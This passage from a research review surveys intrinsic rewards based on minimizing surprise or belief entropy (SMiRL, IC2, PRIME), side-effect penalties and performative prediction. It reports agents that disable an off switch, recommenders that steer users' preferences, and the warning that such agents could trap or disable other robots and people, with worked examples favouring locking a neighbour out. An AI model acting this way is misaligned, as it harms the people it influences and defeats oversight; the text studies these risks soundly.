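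Suppose the agent can open one of three doors. Behind the first is a lamp that is either always on or always off, and the agent doesn't know which. Opening that door teaches it 1 bit, so U = 1. Behind the second is a lamp that the agent knows to be on or off at random, like a fair coin. Opening that door teaches it nothing and exposes it to 1 bit of randomness, so U = −0.5. Behind the third is a lamp that it knows to be always on, so U = 0. The agent opens the first door and learns the state of that lamp, so opening the door again is worth 0. With nothing left to learn, the agent only avoids the random lamp.

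Active inference treats exploration as a way to lower surprise in the long run. Furutanpey and Dustdar instead treat surprise minimization as a consequence of information seeking. They also prove that the learning problem is well behaved while the program keeps the definition of the reward fixed, which it does for 1,000 steps at a time. Agents that switch between rewards lack this guarantee.

PRIME ran with only one set of settings, in two tiny worlds modelled on the small Butterflies and Maze grids. Each world is 10 by 10 cells, with episodes of 100 steps. Each Butterflies episode starts with six butterflies. The table gives averages over fifteen runs, and the maze column shows the highest success rate an agent reached over any 20 episodes in a row.

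| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | 0 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND (novelty seeker) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Agent trained on the task score | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, whereas SMiRL rarely reached the goal in the maze. But RND, which only seeks novelty, also did well in both, so these results don't show that a reward needs two directions. PRIME's success in the maze also fell to 0.04 by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to walk to the goal.

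PRIME's butterfly catching is weak evidence that it learned to reduce disorder. The program estimates what the agent can still learn by counting how often it has taken each action in each cell with a given number of butterflies left. Each catch changes that number, which resets the counts for the whole grid and gives the agent 500 new combinations of cell and action to try. An untried combination earns a reward of about 0.23 and one tried 99 times about 0.004, so each catch makes the whole grid rewarding to explore again. Furutanpey and Dustdar accept that PRIME behaves as a novelty seeker there. By the end of training, the penalty for randomness averaged at most about 0.002 per step, less than half the novelty reward.

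Caught butterflies don't return, so the grid also gets quieter as the agent succeeds, and the agent never faces lasting noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a test with lasting noise and a direct comparison with the agents that switch between rewards to later work. Their experiments support the claim that one reward can drive exploration in both worlds, but only the mathematics supports the claim that the same reward then makes an agent avoid disorder.

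## Whether the agent predicts what it sees or what it believes is out there

An agent that sees only part of its world can often make its view predictable by looking away, as SMiRL could by facing a wall in Fickinger and colleagues' grid worlds. Rhinehart and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) designed Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2) so that an agent would gain nothing by doing this. IC2 is meant to reward steady beliefs, including beliefs about things out of view, instead of steady observations.

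### The goat and the fence

Rhinehart and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a goat that wanders off while the agent chops down a tree. They compare three goals the agent might have.

If the agent is trying to make its next observation predictable, it goes to the part of the field where plants, animals and weather vary least and stays there, regardless of where the goat is.

An agent that seeks certainty, meaning low entropy in its current belief, has to find the goat and keep track of it. It has no reason to interfere with predictable change. If the goat walks the same round every day, the agent always knows where it is.

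The goal behind IC2 is low latent visitation entropy. Latent states are the hidden states that the agent's model uses to describe the world, and the latent visitation is the average of the agent's beliefs about them over an episode. In the illustration, which includes a goat, this average can be concentrated only if the agent knows where the goat is and the goat stays there. The agent therefore finds the goat, builds a fence around it, and finally builds a house in which the weather hardly changes.

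Suppose a particle in the next room jumps at every step to one of four cells, each equally likely. The agent can't see it, so its belief about the particle has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Five such particles, moving independently, would bring the entropy of its belief to 10 bits. The agent's own room is empty, so its observations have no entropy.

The agent could go next door and watch the particle. The agent's belief entropy would then be zero at every step, but the belief would keep changing, and over many steps it would cover all four cells equally. If the agent instead tags the particle, which stops it for good, the belief entropy stays at zero even after the agent leaves.

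Write q_t for the belief at step t and q̄ for the average belief over the episode. Then

H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of D( q_t ‖ q̄ ).

The left-hand side is the latent visitation entropy. On the right, the first term measures how uncertain the agent is on average, and the second measures how much its beliefs vary over time. An agent that never looks at the particle has 2 + 0 bits, one that watches it has 0 + 2, and one that tags it has close to 0 + 0.

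### A model of what is out of view

The agent receives only images, so it has to learn a representation of the environment's hidden state. Its latent state-space model, a neural network, predicts the next hidden state from the previous one and the agent's action, then corrects the prediction when the next image arrives. Training adjusts the network so that it can reconstruct the images from the hidden states. A hidden state has 16 variables with 16 possible values each, so a belief about it can have at most 64 bits of entropy. The program records every belief in the episode and averages them, much as SMiRL keeps a density model of visited states.

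A model that has never encountered a goat has no uncertainty about goats, and Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent with such a model might choose not to move. They therefore train a separate exploration policy to go where the model is poor. Its reward increases with the disagreement among seven versions of the part of the model that predicts the next state. In each round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy collect 20 episodes each. The model learns from all 40, but the control policy learns only from its own 20.

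Training the control policy does not adjust the model either. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but it also keeps the agent from adjusting its model to forget the goat, which would lower belief entropy as effectively as a fence does.

### What each reward asks for

An agent can compute several rewards from the same beliefs, and Rhinehart and colleagues compared four. In the formulas, q̄_t is the average of the beliefs up to step t, p_t is the model's forecast for step t, z is a hidden state, and E is an average over what the agent believes.

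| Reward | Formula | What an agent would do about the goat |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(q_t) | Keep track of it, without minding where it goes |
| Information gain | E[D( q_t ‖ p_t )] | Follow it for as long as it does unexpected things |
| Niche creation | E[log q̄_t(z)] | Find it and fence it in |
| IC2 | −D( q_t ‖ q̄_t ) | Keep its own idea of where the goat is from changing |

Niche creation applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs instead of states. Information gain can lead an agent to create disorder, because the agent may learn more from causing chaos that it only half understands than from standing still. Rhinehart and colleagues also tested the sum of niche creation and information gain.

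For the particle in four cells, the table below gives the reward per step in bits, after many steps in the same situation.

| Situation | Certainty | Information gain | Niche creation | IC2 | Niche creation + information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The particle jumps about unseen | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| The agent watches it jump | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| The particle circles the cells in a known order | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
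| The agent has tagged it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tagging scores higher than everything else only under niche creation. Information gain favours watching, and under certainty a particle on a known circuit scores as highly as a tagged one. When niche creation and information gain are added together, watching and tagging score equally.

The IC2 column is odd because IC2 gives an agent that stays unsure the same reward as one that stays certain. The IC2 reward is the niche creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief, which cancels the penalty for being unsure. Suppose the agent is unsure of the particle for ten steps, then tags it and is certain for the remaining ninety. Under niche creation, its total penalty is 49 bits, compared with 200 if it never looks. Under IC2, its total penalty is 29 bits, because the new belief differs from the average of the old ones, compared with zero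 if it never looks. With exact beliefs, an IC2 agent would therefore do better to leave the particle alone.

Rhinehart and colleagues added the entropy term to encourage exploration, so that the agent might find a broader niche. In their experiments the IC2 agents searched for moving objects, which the arithmetic above does not predict. They may have searched because their beliefs were inexact. The program builds each belief from five sampled guesses about the previous state, and objects in these worlds move along paths rather than jumping at random. Five guesses about an unseen object's path would give a narrow belief that wanders, and IC2 penalizes wandering beliefs. The study does not test this explanation.

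### Three worlds with something to stop

Rhinehart and colleagues chose or built environments in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, other things move, and the agent can affect them.

| | TwoRoom | DefendTheCenter | OneRoomCapture3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | An empty room next to a busy one, seen from above | A circular arena in the game Doom | One large room in 3D |
| What moves | 2 particles in the small version, 5 in the large | Approaching monsters | A bouncing box |
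| What the agent sees | 3 × 3 cells of 5 × 5, or 5 × 5 cells of 15 × 15 | The part of the arena in front of it | The view from a camera |
| What it can do | Move, wait, tag | Turn left or right, shoot | Turn, move forward or back, tag |
| Steps per episode | 100 | 500 | 150 |

They trained each method with three random seeds for five million steps, then ran each resulting policy for 50 episodes, for a total of 150 episodes per method. They also tested a policy that acted at random, a method that rewards empowerment (how much an agent's actions can determine its future), SMiRL on the images, and an "oracle" with privileged information. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, the oracle was a script that went to the nearest moving object and froze it. In DefendTheCenter, it was a network trained on the game's own score, which none of the other agents received.

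IC2 and the reward that sums niche creation and information gain gave the most control across the three worlds. Rhinehart and colleagues report that IC2 came close to expert performance in several of them. SMiRL tended to hide, stopping few objects and keeping few in view, and in TwoRoom it often settled in the empty room. The information-gain agent found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. The empowerment agent looked at them somewhat more often than the random policy in two of the worlds, but did not control them.

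The agents' behavior differed most in the Doom arena. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth across it, because a large monster moving at random is hard to predict, much like a noisy television is for a curious agent. The IC2 agent usually kept rotating in one direction and shot the monsters it came to. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right over the ground it had just cleared. It had no action for standing still, so this was the closest it could get to staring at an empty wall. The certainty agent behaved similarly but killed fewer monsters.

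In OneRoomCapture3D, the IC2 agent tended to approach the box and freeze it. The agent rewarded for niche creation plus information gain trapped the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box with some movement left gives more information gain, and the arithmetic of the four cells fits this. If the trapped box is equally likely to be in either of two positions at each step, niche creation gives −1 bit and information gain gives +1. The total is zero, the same as for a frozen box, so the agent has no reason to freeze it. Freezing the box is disabling, while holding it against a wall is closer to stabilizing because the agent has to stay there.

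In one episode that Rhinehart and colleagues plotted, the niche-creation and IC2 rewards fell while the agent approached the box and rose once it had trapped the box. Like the robot that builds a shelter, the agent benefits from this preparation only if the episode is long enough.

The results are fairly good evidence for the narrow claim that agents in TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D made the world more orderly, and not only their beliefs about it, because the researchers measured the entropy of the objects' true positions, which the agents never saw. The evidence for ranking the rewards is weaker. All 150 episodes for each method come from three trained policies, so they are better evidence of how those policies behave than of how often training produces them. Every world also gave the agent a tag or a gun that stops things at once, so no agent had to build a fence, and the goat example remains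 untested.

### Maxwell's demon

Rhinehart and colleagues were partly inspired by a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A box of gas has two compartments with a weightless door between them. A "demon" watches the molecules and opens the door at the right moments, until they are all on one side. The gas is now more orderly and can push a piston as it spreads out again. In the formula F = U − TS, where U is the energy of the gas, T its temperature and S its entropy, a lower S means a higher F, the energy available for work. Physicists reconcile this gain, which seems to require no work, with the laws of thermodynamics by counting the information processing the demon needs to make its decisions.

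Knowing which of four equal cells holds a molecule is 2 bits of information, which can yield at most 2kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Like Maxwell's demon, an IC2 agent gathers information about moving things and uses it to put them in order. Rhinehart and colleagues expect such agents to build up something equivalent to potential energy, and so to gain control of their surroundings. They call their account of this connection informal, and their experiments don't test it, because they never give the agent a task after it has brought the room under control. The comparison also fails in TwoRoom. Tagging there is permanent, so an agent that has tagged every particle can do nothing more with them, whereas sorted gas can still drive a piston.

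*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston's early writings often conflate the free energy of physics with the free energy that bounds surprise. Maxwell's demon raises the physical quantity, whereas an agent that follows the free energy principle lowers the statistical one.

### Whether quiet senses mean a quiet world

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) use the free energy principle to explain why an agent can work with observations alone. They start from the idea that a living thing has to keep the entropy of the hidden states around it low. It cannot observe those states directly, but they argue that it can lower their entropy by lowering the entropy of its sensations.

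Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, which is a smooth one-to-one mapping with a smooth inverse. No agent with a limited view has such a mapping. If the goat can be in any of four places out of sight, four states produce the same observation.

Friston and Ao list this assumption themselves, along with another: that the senses respond equally strongly to changes across the whole range of states the agent meets. When the one-to-one match holds and the senses are free of noise,

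H(o) = H(s) + E[log |g′(s)|],

where g turns a state s into an observation o, and g′ is the sensitivity, or how much the observation changes when the state changes a little. Suppose the needle of a thermometer moves 2 millimetres per degree. The last term is then always 1 bit, and an agent that steadies the needle by heating and cooling the room also steadies the room. But suppose the agent wraps the thermometer in a blanket and the needle moves only a quarter of a millimetre per degree. The entropy of the needle's position falls by 3 bits, and the temperature varies as much as before. Looking away is the extreme case, in which the sensitivity is zero and the formula no longer connects the two entropies.

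An earlier free-energy paper, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, has a version that accounts for the blanket. In it, the entropy of the hidden states can be no greater than the sensory entropy minus a sensitivity term, so an agent should keep the whole difference small. Wrapping the thermometer lowers both terms by 3 bits and gains nothing. The problem arises when theorists treat the sensitivity term as constant and drop it. *Deep Active Inference* (2017) justifies this by arguing that agents whose sense organs tracked the world badly would not last long, and adds that more general formulations can relax the assumption. The argument is reasonable for sense organs shaped by evolution, but it doesn't cover changes in sensitivity caused by behavior, as when an animal with excellent eyes turns its head away.

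*Embodied inference and spatial cognition* proposes a weaker condition than a one-to-one match. Under this condition, steady sensations are enough if little uncertainty about the hidden states remains once the agent knows its sensations. The agent in the empty room fails even this condition, because its sensory entropy is zero but its remaining uncertainty about the particle is the full 2 bits.

*What is value*, a free-energy paper from 2012, contains the best reply to Rhinehart and colleagues' criticism, though it was published nine years earlier. It observes that an agent's uncertainty depends on how it samples the world, for example on where it looks. It argues that agents expect their future states to reduce uncertainty, and act to make that expectation come true. Eye movements then work like experiments that test the agent's beliefs.

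In simulations, such an agent looks around instead of hiding. In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, an agent sees part of a picture of a face and considers three possibilities: the face is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to a place where looking should reduce its uncertainty, and it has less reason to return to a place it has just looked at.

This reply answers the objection that a free-energy agent would look away, but only by giving the agent an expectation about its own uncertainty. Low sensory surprise is therefore not enough by itself. The reply also doesn't address control, because the face in the simulation stays still. For a particle that jumps about, a drive to reduce uncertainty resembles the information-gain reward, which gives 2 bits per step for watching the particle and nothing for tagging it. A free-energy agent would also need a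 preference for a particle that stays put before it had a reason to tag it.

Other work on the principle makes different assumptions. In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, the one-to-one match is between the average internal state of a system and the average state of its surroundings, given the same sensation. This match can hold even when the goat is unseen, since its average position might be the middle of the field wherever it really is. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) proves that expected free energy limits the surprise of a system's own future states, provided that the system settles into a steady state. These results avoid the original difficulty, but they no longer imply that an agent with quiet senses has quiet surroundings.

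### Agents with richer world models

Rhinehart and colleagues list their model's capacity as a limitation of IC2, since the agent can only stabilize what the model represents. World models have improved since then. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that models with a recurrent memory maintain coherent beliefs over thousands of steps in NetHack, a dungeon game that shows only part of its map, while policies that see only the last few frames deteriorate much sooner. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives its agent a running belief because a single image may not reveal an object behind an obstacle or whether the agent has already been down a corridor.

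An agent with a better model would keep track of more things that are out of view, and each of them could add uncertainty that the agent has a reason to remove. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that these things might include other robots and living creatures. But a better model would also predict those things more accurately. If the model learns that a particle circles the four cells in a fixed order, the belief entropy drops from 2 bits to zero without anyone touching the particle.

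Which effect matters more depends on the reward. Under the certainty reward, good predictions can substitute for control, so an agent with a better model might leave more things alone. Niche creation penalizes the agent by 2 bits per step for the circling particle, however well the agent predicts it, so a better model gives the agent more things to stop and no reason to leave any of them alone. The exception would be a model that represents the whole circuit as a single unchanging state, because the agent's beliefs would then stay steady while the particle moved.

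All of this is inferred from the formulas, and the recent experiments closest to the question use other rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in agents that share one kind of world model. The rewards fall into three groups, which favor curiosity about what the model predicts badly, visits to rarely seen states, and the ability to produce distinguishable outcomes. Curiosity combined with a model that learns by reconstructing its observations gave the most useful models overall. In 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the agents matched one trained on the task itself, while in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. These results support using a curious explorer to build the model, as IC2 does, but they don't show what an agent with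 a good model would do if it were rewarded for keeping its beliefs steady.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in an agent that learned its own world model. The information-gain agent had highly varied observations but rarely visited the goals during its reward-free training, which resembles the watching Rhinehart and colleagues saw. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards its agent for reducing belief entropy, but as a bonus on top of a task. If the agent's belief that a hidden relic lies in a certain place rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits and the agent earns a proportional reward. Once the agent is certain, it earns nothing for staying certain, and the bonus shrinks from one match to the next.

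Researchers could test the inference in a version of TwoRoom where the particles follow fixed circuits. They would train each agent three times, with a model that forgets particles out of view, one that remembers them, and one that has learned their circuits. The certainty agent should tag fewer particles with the third model than with the second, while the niche-creation agent should tag the same number with both.

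## When the source of surprise is another agent or a person

An agent that freezes particles harms nobody, but other robots, animals and people also move in ways that are hard to predict. At the end of their IC2 study, Rhinehart and colleagues say that if several robots rewarded for keeping their beliefs steady worked in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to end its uncertainty about them. An agent released among living things without safeguards might also learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that it could avoid more uncertainty by cooperating with them.

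This is a prediction, since their own agents encountered only particles, a box and the monsters of a computer game. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) notes that researchers rarely study intrinsic rewards with more than one agent, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of the warning, either in simulation or with a deployed system. One test that would be easy to build is to put two IC2 agents in TwoRoom with a tag that also freezes robots. For now, the evidence comes from agents with related objectives.

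The way the rewards are calculated partly supports the warning. Under niche creation, an agent gains as much by freezing a robot as by freezing a particle that moves the same way. But unlike a particle, another agent may undo the freezing, bargain or offer help.

### A neighbour who likes the view

Suppose the agent is in the lit room again, where each picture in the window adds 3 bits of surprise and the shutter takes four steps to close. A neighbour who likes the view reopens the shutter 16 steps after each closing. The agent never sees the neighbour, so only the pictures surprise it. It can choose among three plans.

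- It can close the shutter again every time, at 12 bits per closing.
- It can lock the neighbour out for good, which takes ten steps, and then close the shutter once.
- It can spend two steps making an agreement and then close the shutter. The neighbour leaves it closed except for six steps at the end of every hundred, which include the time the agent needs to close it again.

The table gives total surprise in bits.

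| Horizon | Keep closing | Lock the neighbour out | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12 | 42 | 18 |
| 100 steps | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| 1,000 steps | 600 | 42 | 198 |

All three plans include closing the shutter once, so only the other steps matter. Each later closing takes four steps and locking the neighbour out takes ten, so the lock beats repeated closing once it has prevented three closings, after a little over 60 steps. The agreement beats the lock over the first hundred steps, when the talks and the promised view together take eight steps, but not over two hundred, when they take fourteen.

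The lock adds to the agent's surprise once and the view adds to it every hundred steps, so the further ahead the agent looks, the less it gains from sharing. If the lock were harder, the agent would only have to look further ahead before locking became the better choice. If locking took 70 steps, sharing would still be better over 1,000 steps, with 198 bits of surprise against 222 for locking, but not over 2,000.

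A useful neighbour changes the result at every horizon. Suppose the wind also blows the shutter open every 25 steps, and closing it takes the agent four steps alone but two with help. The wind adds 48 bits per hundred steps if the agent works alone and 24 if the neighbour helps. The help saves 24 bits and the view adds 18, so the agent does better to keep the agreement however far ahead it looks. This is the exception that Rhinehart and colleagues allow for. Because the neighbour's own interests don't enter into these sums, the exception lasts only as long as the neighbour is useful. With a better latch on the shutter, the agent would again do better to lock the neighbour out.

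### Taking someone's lunch to keep things as they were

An agent can frustrate a person without having any goal that concerns them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties meant to stop an agent from doing accidental damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s, s′),

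where r is the task reward, d measures how far the present state s has moved from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

One of their test worlds is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant on a small grid. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish one square closer to a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt.

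The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Under that baseline, the loss of the dish counts as damage even when the person eats it. Relative reachability, one of the three measures of damage, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. Suppose the restaurant has 100 possible states, and 80 of them include the dish. Once the person has eaten, the agent can never reach those 80 again, and the penalty is 0.8 at every step. If the agent has pushed the dish off the belt, it might lose only 30 states, for a penalty of 0.3. The agent is therefore penalized less for pushing the dish off the belt than for letting the person eat it.

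Agents with this penalty interfered with the dish in the experiment. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. A second measure, based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals, led to the same interference. A third measure tracked only whether the agent could return to the starting state. No action made that possible, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and made no difference. Krakovna and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each setting and tuned β separately for each one, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the result.

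The interference disappeared when the researchers compared the present state with the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, since the person eats in that case too. But this baseline led to other failures. Where the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from a belt, some agents collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have without them. In a world with an off switch that would have ended the episode before they reached their goal, some agents disabled it. Every combination tested in all the worlds failed in at least one. A version that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment did best, but the researchers did not test it with the off switch.

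Comparing everything with the starting state is much like fitting a density model to that state and never refitting it. An ordinary SMiRL agent might behave differently in the restaurant, because a moving dish surprises it, but a dish that someone has eaten stops moving, just like one the agent has pushed off the belt. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with a fixed picture of how things should be will interfere with people, but weaker evidence about an agent that updates its picture from experience.

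### Forecasts that change the people they describe

A system that only makes forecasts can influence people too. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such effects are common when predictions concern people and are sometimes the purpose of the prediction, as when doctors predict an illness so they can prevent it.

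Perdomo and colleagues work out a simple biased-coin example that also applies to people. Suppose there are two equally large groups of customers. Without a forecast, customers in the first group buy with probability 0.7 and those in the second with 0.3. Each forecast shifts a customer's probability by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 0.5. The second group mirrors the first, so the table shows only the first. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and what the customer does, where buying counts as 1 and not buying as 0.

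| Forecast | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The forecast of 0.75 comes exactly true, but the exaggerated forecast of 0.83 has a lower error because it makes customers in each group behave more alike. This lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the change in error into learning, which fits people as they are, and steering, which moves them to where they are easier to predict. Going from 0.75 to 0.83 adds 0.007 to the error on the customers as they were, and changing the customers removes 0.011. Steering can also increase the error, as when drivers fill a road because a traffic service predicted it would be empty.

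Ordinary retraining does not lead to the exaggerated forecast. A system that starts by forecasting 0.70 observes 0.74, forecasts that next, observes 0.748, and approaches 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at such a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the error measure is suitable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that learn as the data arrive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the system sees never contradict it. The system has still moved its customers from 0.70 to 0.75, but it has no tendency to push them further.

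That can change when a designer adds another layer of training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a program two random numbers to predict. Both average zero, so forecasting zero for each minimizes the error at any one step. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for each gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always forecasting 0.51 for the first number and zero for the second lowers the error to 1.26 after the first step, because the second number no longer varies.

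A program trained in the usual way did not learn to make the false forecast, because it adjusted its forecasts only to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make the false forecast, even though the measure of success was the same. Learners that happened to steady the second number had lower errors later, so the training copied them.

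A similar result appeared in their toy news recommender, which had to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also changed its users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left, so a recommender can become more accurate by losing the users whose clicks it predicts badly.

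Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how strong they are in real services, but it does show that the choice of training method can strengthen them. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less in those below that level. Moving each learner between separate copies of the world, so that it could not benefit from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the number test but did not work in the recommender.

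Reinforcement learning can find the gain from steering directly, because it rewards an agent for the later effects of its actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users whose preferences drift as they use the service. The users' choices are partly random, and how random depends on what they like. Given one item worth 1 point to them and another worth nothing, users choose the better item 73% of the time at one of the simulation's settings and 98% of the time at a more consistent one. The average surprise of their choice is 0.84 bits at the first setting and 0.13 bits at the second.

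The recommender's reward was engagement rather than predictability, but consistent users engage more. The table compares three recommenders by total engagement and by how much users would have valued the same recommendations under their original preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
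| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Without the penalty, the agent pushed users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. The penalty favours recommendations that would also have suited users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown items at random. Carroll and colleagues warn against keeping people's preferences fixed, since people also change for good reasons. They chose a setup in which the agent would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they note that real services may differ.

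Steering may be hard to detect from a system's accuracy alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still produce forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. The customer example is a simple case, because checking the 0.75 forecast against sales would reveal no error, even though the customers would have behaved differently without the forecast.

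### Steadier office workers, in simulation

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, an agent receives the SMiRL reward itself and acts on simulated people. It sets hourly electricity prices for an office so that workers move their use to hours when power is cheap. Each step is one day. The agent's main reward is for a low energy bill, and the SMiRL reward depends on the workers' consumption in each hour of the day.

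The simulated workers' consumption varied less from day to day than under a price setter without the SMiRL reward. The program also reached the same energy reward after roughly 50,000 training steps instead of 110,000. The SMiRL reward helped only at intermediate weights. A weight of 0.01 had no noticeable effect, and with weights of 0.25 or more the program did worse than without SMiRL.

The researchers present stability as good for the workers too, because they would not have to cope with constantly changing prices. However, the workers moved much of their energy use into the hours just before the price peak, which would be bad for the grid if many offices did the same. The researchers attribute this to the energy reward, which does not account for such peaks, rather than to SMiRL.

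This experiment comes closest to applying surprise minimization to people, but it is weak evidence for the warning. The workers were simulated by a program that shifted its electricity use when prices rose, and the agent could influence them only by changing the price. Some of the steadiness may have come from steadier prices alone. The study was preparation for an experiment with real office workers, whose reactions would be harder to predict.

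### Partners who are easier to predict

An agent can control another agent without stopping it. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) give the example of two beach volleyball players and a ball that falls between them. A player will find it hard to learn to play alongside a partner who keeps switching between going for the ball and holding back. If the player clearly steps back, the partner's choice is easy, and the partner goes for the ball.

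Their agent plays repeated rounds with a partner or opponent whose strategy can change between rounds. It estimates each strategy from what happened in the previous round. In one version, it loses one point whenever its estimate changes and nothing when the estimate stays the same. The total reward is

r = (1 − β) r_task + β r_stable,

where r_stable is this penalty and β sets its weight. The researchers report that the stability reward made it easier to learn the tasks in simulations of driving, communication and robot handling.

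Wang and colleagues compare their method with SMiRL and explain why they did not use SMiRL's reward. An opponent who switches at random between two familiar strategies is hard to play against, but a density model gives it a fairly low surprise score because both strategies are common in the data the model was fitted to. Penalizing each switch addresses the problem directly.

The task reward matters here because a volleyball player needs a partner who can hit the ball. At β = 1 only stability counts, and a partner who could do nothing would have a perfectly stable strategy. An agent can also benefit at another's expense by influencing them without force. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes a self-driving car that first builds trust with a speeding driver and then gradually slows down near traffic or roadworks. The driver may be safer as a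 result, but the car's own reward determines what it leads the driver to do.

In Kaiser and Hamann's robot swarms, surprise minimization leads to collective behaviour. Each robot has one neural network that chooses its actions and another that predicts what its sensors will detect next. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the pairs of networks whose predictions are most accurate. In the basic simulation, 100 robots move on a grid, and each senses whether the 14 cells around it are occupied.

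When robots are scattered at random over 11% of a 30 by 30 grid, a network that always predicts empty cells is right about 89% of the time. The robots can do better by forming patterns, because a robot whose neighbours stay in place can predict every sensor. Robots evolved to predict their sensors assemble themselves into structures without being rewarded for building anything.

This supports the case for cooperation, but the experiment allows little conflict. All the robots in a swarm have the same networks, and evolution selects them by their combined accuracy, so no robot gains by being predictable at another's expense. They also can't damage one another. However, a robot can't move into an occupied cell, so robots in a tightly packed group hold one another in place. An outsider could not tell from the sensor readings alone whether they were cooperating or trapping each other.

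Better prediction can also replace control, but only under some measures of surprise, as with the circling particle. Suppose the neighbour gives up the view in exchange for a lamp, which it lights for the last six steps of every hundred. An agent that predicts each step from the step count soon learns exactly when the lamp will come on. Its total surprise is 18 bits, from the talks and from closing the shutter, compared with 42 bits for locking the neighbour out.

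On Berseth and colleagues' measure, the punctual lamp counts as disorder, like the wall clock. It adds about 0.33 bits per step, or roughly 330 bits over 1,000 steps. An agent with that reward would still do better to lock the neighbour out.

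## Whether a goal of staying steady limits control or keeps extending it

Once the agent has locked the neighbour out and closed the shutter, its view never changes and it has no surprise left to remove. Some researchers conclude that such goals are safer than open-ended ones because an agent can fully achieve them. Others reply that an agent that must keep things as they are has a reason to guard against anything that could change them, and can always add another lock.

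### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts the case for safety into mathematical form, although its inventors wanted to explain animals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as blood glucose and body temperature, each with its own set point. The drive is the distance of the whole list from its set points:

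D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m),

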